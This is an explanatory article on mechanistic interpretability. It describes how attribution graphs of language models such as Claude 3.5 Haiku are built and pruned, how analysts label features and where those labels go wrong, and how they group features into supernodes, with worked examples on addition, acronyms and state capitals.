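# Feature labeling, supernodes and the human reading of attribution graphs

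## What does a pruned attribution graph leave for a person to do?

An attribution graph maps the internal steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, internal components that were active while the model processed it, and candidate next words. Its edges record how strongly one node contributed to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe in human terms what happens inside neural networks, use these graphs to work out how a model recalls a fact, adds two numbers or plans a rhyme. A program computes the graph, but people have mostly had to interpret it.

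Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build and prune the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Features and the replacement model

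A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with many artificial neurons. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, a vector of numbers at each position that later layers take as input.

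Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, sparse network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to something a person would recognise, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

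For attribution graphs, the second network is usually a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Training penalises both errors in the reproduced output and the amount of feature activity. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

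A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore used a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors back in as fixed quantities and keeps the attention patterns that the original model had on that prompt. Its output matches the original's exactly, though it may compute that output differently.

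### Nodes, edges and influence

The graph describes the local replacement model and has four types of node: prompt tokens, active features at particular token positions, candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

An edge represents the direct effect of one node on another. For two features, its weight is the activation of the source multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. That strength sums every linear route from source to target, whether through the residual stream or through attention heads. With attention held fixed, the weights of the edges entering a feature sum to the input that the feature receives before its activation threshold applies. If a Dallas feature has an edge of weight 3 to a Texas feature, the Dallas feature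 supplied three units of the Texas feature's input on that prompt. An effect that passes through a third feature appears as separate edges. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released in 2025, performs this computation for publicly available models.

Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer in the prompt, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns, but the basic graphs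 described here lack them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program has to discard most of the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. To calculate influence, it replaces each edge weight with its absolute value and rescales the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. For example, if the output "Austin" takes 60 per cent of its input from feature F, and F takes half of its input from feature G, the path from G through F has a strength of 0.3. If G also supplies 10 per cent of the input to "Austin" directly, its influence is 0.4. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over all paths is A + A² + A³ and so on. Because the calculation drops the signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high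 as one that promotes it.

Influence is a reasonable guide to a feature's importance. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and found that a feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a chosen share of the total, 80 per cent by default. A similar step then prunes the edges. This typically leaves about 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for a person to manage. They varied the node threshold on one prompt that asks for an acronym, as follows.

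| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. After pruning, the discarded nodes count as errors too. A second, stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features. If a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and errors supply 20 per cent of the input at each of its three steps, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of single-layer ones had nearly equal completeness, 0.80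 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Cross-layer graphs tend to have shorter paths, so there are fewer steps at which errors can enter.

Neither score measures whether anyone understands the graph. A graph could score 0.95 on both and consist entirely of features that nobody can name.

### The Dallas prompt

The standard example in this literature is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku this prompt with "Fact:" in front. A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from Dallas to Austin.

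Their finished diagram has a handful of labeled boxes. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" leads to "say Austin", where "say" marks features that promote a particular next token. A parallel branch runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to the same "say Austin" box. The diagram supports the two-step reading, but the underlying graph also has direct positive connections from Dallas features to the output "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate side by side. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, reports the same combination in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model from Google, on a reworded prompt.

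This diagram is easy to follow, but the pruned graph behind it is much harder to read. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its only words are its tokens. One of the nodes for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B is named 20-clt-hp:74108. The graph shows where this feature sits in the model, how active it was on the word "is", and what it is connected to, but a person or another program has to find out that it has anything to do with capitals.

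The number of such nodes depends on the transcoder and the threshold. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, obtained 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt with a cross-layer transcoder. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used single-layer transcoders and a much harsher threshold of 0.40, and kept 42. At 0.70, on other prompts, their graphs had about 585. The human annotation of the Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and graphs, uses 21 features in five named groups. Birardi and Paulo report a replacement score of 0.30 for this annotation, so less than a third of the influence from prompt to answer runs entirely through the features the annotator chose.

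### The work that remains

An analyst has to make several kinds of judgement to reduce hundreds of numbered nodes to five or six boxes. One is deciding what each feature means. The main evidence for this is outside the graph, in the passages of text where the feature is most active and in the tokens it promotes.

The analyst also has to choose which nodes matter. Influence ranks the nodes, but many high-ranking ones are dull. On an addition problem, for example, many features represent only that the text involves numbers, and many others only make the next token more likely to be a number. The model needs these features, but they do not explain how it arrives at the right number. Lindsey and colleagues call such circuits "boring" and largely leave them aside. For the same reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account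 for.

The analyst then groups the chosen nodes into supernodes, which are sets of nodes treated as one unit. For example, several features may all concern Texas. One of those in the Haiku graph responds to Texas law and government in particular, but the legal side hardly matters on this prompt, so the analyst can put that feature in the "Texas" supernode with the others. The analyst also decides which connections between supernodes to draw as arrows, and each one left out makes the diagram simpler than the graph.

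Reading a pruned graph produces a hypothesis. Both of the 2025 Anthropic papers state this explicitly, because the graph describes the local replacement model and the original model may work differently. The analyst therefore has to make a claim that could turn out false, for instance that Haiku represents Texas before it arrives at Austin, and then test it on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this by setting the features of one supernode to a negative multiple of their normal activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. In another experiment, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

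The usual estimate for this work is one to two researcher-hours per graph. Patel and colleagues give that as the time needed to annotate a graph fully, citing Lindsey and colleagues. But Lindsey and colleagues wrote that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation may take longer. Their estimate seems to be an impression from their own practice rather than a measurement, and a clear overall picture is less than a full annotation. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) puts the effort at "a few hours" even for prompts of tens of words.

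The figure of one to two hours per graph also leaves out time spent on unsuccessful attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By the time of the joint review in 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Even at one to two hours each, reading them all would take one person about three and a half to seven years of full-time work.

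## How is a feature labeled, and how do labels go wrong?

A label such as "Texas" or "say a capital" is an analyst's summary of what a feature responds to or does, inferred from a sample of the text on which the feature is active. Most readers of a finished diagram see only the labels, so a mistake in a label carries over into the account of how the model works.

Ameisen and colleagues labeled the features in their graphs by hand. They sometimes started from a language model's label but generally found human labels more reliable.

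### Reading a feature by hand

The analyst works from a feature visualization, a page of evidence about one feature. Most of the page is passages from public text collections, highlighted to show how active the feature was on each token. Ameisen and colleagues took their passages from two general collections, Common Corpus and the Pile (without its books), and from two sets of conversations between people and AI assistants.

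Labeling a feature naturally starts with its top activations, the passages on which it is most strongly active. Anthropic's 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For features like these, the highlighting falls on the same word in passage after passage, so the analyst needs little else to choose a label.

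The visualization also includes passages where the feature is less active, down to zero. The analyst should read some of these, because a feature may be active on the prompt at well below its maximum, and for a different reason than in its top passages. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature responds to Michael Jordan but more strongly to the word "synergy". Anyone who read only its top passages would probably call it "synergy" and dismiss it as irrelevant to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues kept it and grouped it with the other Michael Jordan features. However, weak activations are often polysemantic, so the passages may have nothing in common.

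The feature's logit effects appear alongside the passages. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Each feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the feature directly makes more or less likely. Ameisen and colleagues say that logit effects are typically more meaningful in later layers. The list of tokens can almost define a feature near the end of the model, but it may look arbitrary for a feature in an early layer, which has much of its effect through other features.

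If the label is still unclear, the analyst can look at the feature's neighbours in the attribution graph. Suppose a feature has vague top activations, but on the Dallas prompt it receives strong input from Dallas features and sends strong output to "say Austin" features. "Texas" is then a reasonable guess. But the label depends on the neighbours' labels, which may also be guesses. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the analyst uses the graph to name the feature and then uses the name to explain the graph.

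Looking at a feature's connections across all prompts does not fully avoid this problem. The part of a connection that runs directly through the residual stream depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest of these connections for a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model. Many led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Because so many features share one residual stream, two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but that weight has no effect on what the model does. The list made more sense after the researchers accounted for how often the features were active together, which removed many unrelated features but kept another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee.

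The work needed to label a feature depends mostly on its position in the model. Input features, which respond to particular tokens or closely related ones, are common in early layers and can be labeled from the highlighted token. Output features, which promote particular tokens, are common in late layers and can be labeled from their logit effects.

Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, and neither the highlighted token nor the list of promoted tokens names the concept. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the opposite of "small", a group of features becomes active on the final token, an opening quotation mark, just before the model gives an antonym. To label these features "antonym", an analyst has to notice a relation between an adjective earlier in each passage and the next word. Any small set of passages has many properties in common, and the analyst has to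 pick one. Lindsey and colleagues describe the labels in their published graphs as "very rough interpretations" that leave out considerable detail.

### Addition as a check on labels

Most features have no known correct label to check against, so a label can seem right to everyone who reads the passages that activate the feature and still be wrong. Features for addition are an exception, because there are few enough addition problems to try them all.

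The Anthropic team studied the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with "95". They ran all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was on the equals sign. An operand plot shows one feature's results as a grid, with the first number along one side, the second along the other, and a mark wherever the feature was active. A feature for a particular sum produces a diagonal line, because pairs with the same sum, such as 40+55, 41+54 and 42+53, lie on a diagonal. A feature that depends on the last digits of both numbers produces a regular grid of dots. For prompts of this form, the plot fully describes when the feature is active, so no one has to interpret text.

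The plots revealed two routes to the answer. The first route estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The second route finds the last digit. A number ending in 9 activates an "add _9" feature, where the underscore stands for any digits, and this leads to "_6 + _9" and then to "sum = _5". The approximate size and exact last digit together determine the answer, 95. Features like "_6 + _9" are called lookup-table features because each acts like one entry in a memorised addition table.

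The lookup-table step has to be there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold applies, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so the contributions of the first and second numbers simply add up. Write f(a, b) for the input that a feature receives on the problem a + b. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "sum = 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive as well, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes 5. It follows that features for the individual numbers cannot produce a general sum feature in one step. Ameisen and colleagues identify the lookup-table features as the intermediate step.

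The team had also tried the usual method of labeling these features from text passages alone. They report many mistakes and describe one most fully, in which they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature. The labels sound similar but lead to different predictions, as do the labels of other features in the same circuit.

| Problem | "_6 + _9" active? | "sum = _5" active? | "sum = _95" active? |
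|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 + 19 = 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 47 + 48 = 95 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 + 23 = 35 | No | Yes | No |

Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, in either order. The mistaken label therefore fit every problem where the feature was active, but it also fit 800 problems where the feature should be inactive.

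The passages that Lindsey and colleagues published for this feature make the mistake easy to understand. One is a scanned table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurement periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The current one began at minute 6 of the hour, and the model is about to predict that it ended at minute 45. Another is a table of business costs that rise by roughly $9,000 a month. The last entry was $26,880, so the next one begins with 35. The third is a list of scientific references, which are common in the public collections. The model is about to give the year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

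In each case, the next number visibly ends in 5, but the 6 and the 9 are much harder to find. In the astronomical table, the reader has to work out the length of the earlier periods. The year 1959 does not appear in the reference to *Polymer*, so the model must have learned when the journal began. An analyst looking for a common property would naturally settle on the final 5, because it is visible every time.

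Checking the logit effects would not have revealed the mistake, because a "_6 + _9" feature directly promotes numbers ending in 5, just as a "sum = _5" feature would. The passages and the logit effects are not independent evidence for the label, since both reflect that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

An analyst could have ruled out the label only by finding a passage in which a sum ended in 5 and the feature was inactive. But feature visualizations contain only passages selected because the feature was active. One passage that does not fit is enough to show that a label is too narrow, but the visualizations are much less useful for showing that a label is too broad.

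Labeling a lookup-table feature by the number that follows it can also misrepresent what the model does with the result. Haiku correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the "4 + 5" features push the model towards saying "9", as they would if the sum were the whole problem. Other features respond to the remaining multiplication, and when they are active, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The label "say 9" would describe the first effect, which the model has to override here, but omit the second, which helps it reach 27.

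Ameisen and colleagues had two other difficulties with the addition features. They struggled to tell apart low-precision features that work at different scales, and to tell whether a feature responded only to a limited set of numbers or just appeared to because those numbers were common in the text collections. They do not say how many features they mislabeled, but they were experienced researchers working on one of the most orderly tasks a language model performs. They expected labels to be worse in less orderly areas, such as the many slightly different features involved in refusing a request.

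### Labels that are broader than features

The "sum = _5" label was too broad. Ameisen and colleagues think human interpretations are typically "much too coarse" to account for a feature's precise activation profile, meaning how active it is on each token of each text. They treat this as a major source of error, in addition to the transcoder's imperfect reproduction of the original model. A better transcoder would shrink the error nodes in a graph, but labels like "Texas" would still leave out much of what the features do.

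The team tested one common type of label, "say X", by writing twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looking for any feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature should be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to be less general in larger transcoders.

Researchers call this feature splitting. A larger transcoder has room for more features, so it may learn several features for narrower versions of a concept instead of one for the whole concept. Each "during" feature may correspond to a different kind of context in which the word is likely to come next. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that would otherwise belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An analyst would almost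 certainly label it "US cities", which would be wrong for the country's two largest cities.

This matters most when someone compares graphs. If the diagrams for two prompts both contain a "say 'during'" box, the boxes might contain different features with different inputs, so the shared label doesn't establish that the model uses the same mechanism on both. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalises across prompts. Smaller transcoders might have features closer to the level of the labels, but they would also capture less of the model's computation.

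The test covered only one word and twelve prompts, and other features appear to be more general. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they put in language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Labels such as "antonym" therefore seem better supported than "say 'during'", at least on these prompts. A test like this is needed to find out which labels are well supported, because a label's wording doesn't show how many features it covers.

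### The choice of text

The addition team's uncertainty about which numbers were merely common in their text is an example of an older problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a unit's top activations can suggest a clear meaning that disappears when the text changes. BERT is a language model from 2018 that produces numerical representations of text rather than writing it. The researchers studied individual neurons in its final layer, using a single representation for each sentence.

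In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated one of them, neuron 221, asked about the meaning of songs. In a collection of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with a date and were about historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out or handling objects such as documents and business cards. An analyst with only one of the three collections would have seen consistent examples and had no reason to doubt a label based on them.

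To find out how common this was, they tested 25 randomly chosen neurons on four collections totalling about 625,000 sentences. Two people examined each set of ten top sentences and noted any pattern. They did the same for 29 sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real properties of the sentences, but they changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

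The researchers also tested 33 random directions in BERT's representation space. These directions correspond to no neuron, and there was no reason to expect them to be meaningful. Both annotators found patterns for 82 per cent of them. A clear pattern in a unit's top activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the unit to represent that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, the six annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 patterns per direction for one to 1.6 for another. The researchers also found some directions along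 which the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four collections, so these explanations don't imply that units have no stable meaning. They advise testing interpretations on more than one dataset.

It is unclear how far this applies to the features in attribution graphs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* concerns neurons and random directions, which have some value on every sentence. Transcoder features are inactive on most text, so they may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes a similar argument about neurons that predict particular next tokens, which it says are more likely to behave consistently than ordinary neurons. Its experiments also used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples included text from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could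 still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

Ameisen and colleagues likewise use several collections, which should help, but a mixed collection still contains more of some kinds of text than others. The examples for "_6 + _9" include many journal references, which reflects the contents of the public datasets as well as the feature's behaviour. Anthropic trained Haiku's transcoder on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, while the published visualizations use open datasets, so a feature's most characteristic contexts in training might be rare or missing in the passages an analyst sees. The addition features show that uneven text can cause confusion even with transcoder features, but not that the confusion is as severe as it was in BERT.

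### Causes and effects at a distance

Highlighting shows the token on which a feature is active, but not which earlier tokens made it active, and analysts tend to look for the cause nearby. Logit effects are similarly limited because they cover only the next token, while a feature may affect the model's output much later. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "locality bias" in their paper on ADAG, a system that describes attribution graphs automatically.

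They measured how often it matters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They randomly chose 128 neurons from each layer and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to its first 128 tokens, for the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They then used gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would alter another, to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of what activated the neurons only in the first three layers, and for less and less of it in later layers.

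Arora and colleagues took 100 documents and looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time. A list of the tokens it promotes immediately would have missed this contribution. The problem was greater in early layers than in late ones, which fits Ameisen and colleagues' observation that logit effects are more informative towards the end of a model.

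These measurements are of ordinary neurons, and the figures may differ for transcoder features. They also exclude the beginning-of-text token, which received most of the attribution in later layers. But individual transcoder features can depend on distant text. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature became active in the astronomical table because of the period lengths in previous rows.

Features can also affect words well after the position where they are active. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are active on the line break, before the second line begins. The next word is "His", and "rabbit" comes only at the end of the line. An analyst who looked only at the next word would not know why the features were active. The attribution graph helps because its edges connect different positions, so it is worth checking a feature's neighbours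 before labeling it. But the graph covers only one prompt, and a label is supposed to describe the feature in general.

### When a rough label is good enough

Ameisen and colleagues accept that many of their labels are imperfect, but say the labels still allowed them to find significant structure in the graphs. Whether this answer is enough depends on what an analyst wants to claim.

A partly correct label works well when the claim needs only the part that is right. On the acronym prompt, all that matters for producing "DAG" is that "digital" starts with D, and the three "digital" features all have positive edges to the same later nodes, so an analyst doesn't need to establish how they differ. Likewise, a feature that responds mainly to Texas law can be labeled "Texas" on the Dallas prompt without harm, provided that it does not respond equally to the law of every other state.

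A rough label is not good enough when the claim depends on the distinction that the label blurs. If the team had kept "sum = _5" as the label for the "_6 + _9" feature, their diagram would have shown features for the two numbers leading directly to a feature for the last digit of the sum. It would have omitted the lookup table, the main discovery about how Haiku adds, and shown a step that the model's features cannot perform.

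Experiments on the model might not reveal such a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects of changing any features, which usefully kept them from adjusting the labels to suit the results. But two labels may predict the same result. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature in the *Polymer* reference, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The correct labels predict this change, but so would the incorrect labels "sum = _5" and "sum = _8". To tell these labels apart, an analyst has to change the problem and see when each feature is active.

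Few subjects let researchers plot a feature's activity across all possible inputs as thoroughly as addition does. Nobody can list every harmful request, for example. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that in ordinary language they have been putting features with specialised roles under broad labels such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request". They suggest that finer distinctions will require either a better understanding of how features relate geometrically or automated interpretation that is better than human labeling.

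An analyst can still partly check a label with a test like the one for "during". The analyst writes new prompts, as varied as possible, on which the feature should be active if the label is right, and counts how often it is. A dozen prompts were enough to show that Haiku's transcoder had no general "say 'during'" feature. A few sums such as 47+48 would have been enough to correct the label "sum = _5".

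## What makes several features one supernode?

An analyst puts nodes in one supernode because they share a role on a particular prompt. Each feature node pairs a feature with the token position where it is active, so a supernode is a set of these pairs. If a Texas feature is active on both "Dallas" and "is", the graph has two nodes for it, and the analyst may put both or only one in the "Texas" supernode. The labeled boxes in a finished diagram are supernodes, although some contain a single node.

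Ameisen and colleagues call the supernode a "not-very-principled abstraction". They use it because one concept is usually spread across several nodes, and a diagram showing each node separately would be nearly as hard to read as the pruned graph.

### Why one concept takes up several nodes

One reason to group nodes is that the same feature is often active on several neighbouring tokens. Lindsey and colleagues typically found that these nodes had similar inputs and outputs, although each could have its own connections. This suggests that some features keep track of the context from one token to the next, and merging their nodes loses little information. Merging would lose much more in Haiku's couplet about the rabbit, where the graph has "rabbit" features on the line break and separate "say 'rabbit'" features near the end of the second line. The early activity on the line break is the evidence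 that Haiku plans its rhyme, and a single "rabbit" supernode would hide it.

Another reason is feature splitting, which the test with twelve "during" prompts illustrates. In the smallest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. An analyst who wants to say that the model is about to write "during" has to build that concept from whichever narrow features are active.

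Similar features also form chains across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of single-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. A likely cause is that the values in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. The model rescales the stream before each layer, so a contribution of fixed size has less and less effect, and later layers have to amplify it to maintain that effect. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the whole chain with one feature that contributes to every later layer. On this prompt, it reduced the chain to Copenhagen features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a cross-layer graph of a capital-city analogy, compared with 3.7 for the single-layer version.

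Merging a chain can hide part of the model's mechanism, however. In the single-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the later layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so if the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism, as the researchers acknowledge. Grouping the single-layer features by hand would create a related problem. Edges between features always lead from an earlier layer to a later one, but a "Copenhagen" supernode and a "Denmark" supernode would have arrows in both directions, so the diagram would contain a loop that the original graph does not.

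Researchers cannot always tell whether several similar features come from the model or from the transcoder. In their joint review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that has to find a word that rhymes with "bent". The graphs contain features for "-ent" rhymes, but also features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The model may be combining several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rhyme into several features, and the reviewers do not know which.

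The reviewers have a similar concern about addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show lookup-table features. The reviewers suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures such as the helix, because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. In that case, grouping the lookup-table features into a supernode partly restores a structure that the transcoder split up. But if the model uses many separate rules, the same supernode hides the differences between them.

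In an appendix on similar features, Ameisen and colleagues write that, whatever the explanation for the similarity, they think an individual feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to some component of the mechanism. A supernode is meant to capture that component more completely than any one feature could.

### The acronym graph

For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research model gives "DAG" a probability of 0.992. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so the model has to produce all three letters in one step.

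The differences between the "digital" features do not matter here because the answer uses only the word's first letter, D. The analysts therefore put the three features in one "Digital" supernode and made similar supernodes for "Analytics" and "Group".

"Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each start a path to the answer. The "Digital" features lead to features that promote tokens starting with D, labeled "say D_" in the diagram, where the underscore stands for other letters. Similarly, "Analytics" leads to "say _A" and "Group" to "say _G". Another supernode, "say DA_", receives input from both "Digital" and "Analytics". All three paths lead to "say DAG" and then to the output.

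In the first step of each path, attention heads carry information about the word from its token position to the final position, where the features for its initial letter amplify it. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents what the attention heads contribute without intermediate features.

Two more supernodes deal with the format of the answer. One contains features for saying or continuing an acronym, and the other contains features for an N at the start of an acronym. The model needs both because the prompt already includes the opening bracket and the N. The word "National" has very little influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph cannot show.

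The boxes in the diagram look alike, but they can contain very different numbers of features. The say "D_" supernode contains six, and the say "_A" supernode contains only one. The interactive graph lists each member feature's edges individually. The table below gives the listed edges from five supernodes to one feature in the say "DA_" supernode, along with their sums.

| Source supernode | Edges from its members | Sum |
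|---|---|---|
| Analytics | +0.083, +0.065, +0.056, +0.047 | +0.251 |
| Digital | +0.098, +0.045, +0.017 | +0.160 |
| say "D_" | +0.054, +0.034, +0.019 | +0.107 |
| say "_A" | +0.038 | +0.038 |
| Group | +0.007, −0.005, −0.011 | −0.009 |

The totals make sense for a feature that promotes "DA". The words that supply the D and the A contribute the most, and the word that supplies the G contributes almost nothing.

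The same list also shows how much discretion the analysts had. They left a fourth "digital" feature, which responds to the word in compound nouns, out of the "Digital" supernode, although its edge of +0.016 is about the same as that of the group's weakest member. They may have had a good reason, since this feature is in layer 9 and the three members are all in layer 1. But the finished diagram doesn't show that there was a decision to make.

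### Grounds for membership

Ameisen and colleagues say they sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features with similar effects on the output tokens or similar connections to the input tokens, and sometimes features with similar edges in the graph. The choice depends on the claim the analyst wants to make about the mechanism. Input features such as "digital" are naturally grouped by context, while the features in a group such as 'say "D_"' are grouped by the tokens they promote.

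These grounds for grouping features can conflict. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in Haiku's final layers that are active just before a certain token but make that token less likely. One such feature in the Dallas graph is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, but lowers its probability. Its top activations would look much like those of a "say Austin" feature. An analyst who grouped features by context would therefore probably put it in the "say Austin" supernode, while one who grouped them by logit effects would keep it out. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

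Ameisen and colleagues have two further preferences that help in cases like this. They generally want the nodes in a supernode to promote each other, and they want the members' effects on later nodes to have the same sign. The second preference would keep the discouraging feature out of "say Austin", because it affects the output in the opposite direction from the other members.

The first preference is useful mainly for groups that span several layers, such as the Copenhagen chain or the say "D_" group, which has members in layers 11, 12 and 13. It cannot help with the "Digital" supernode, whose three features are all in layer 1, because features in the same layer have no edges between them and so cannot promote each other.

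Neither preference requires the members of a supernode to mean the same thing. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence, and the graph has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts from Jordan's name and leads to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The members of a supernode can promote one target and suppress another, as long as they all affect each target in the same direction.

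The supernode at the start of the second path combines features that respond to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that respond to Jordan and to something unrelated. The polysemantic features include the one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include polysemantic features as long as they share a facet relevant to the prompt, and only Jordan's name in this prompt would explain the "synergy" feature's activity.

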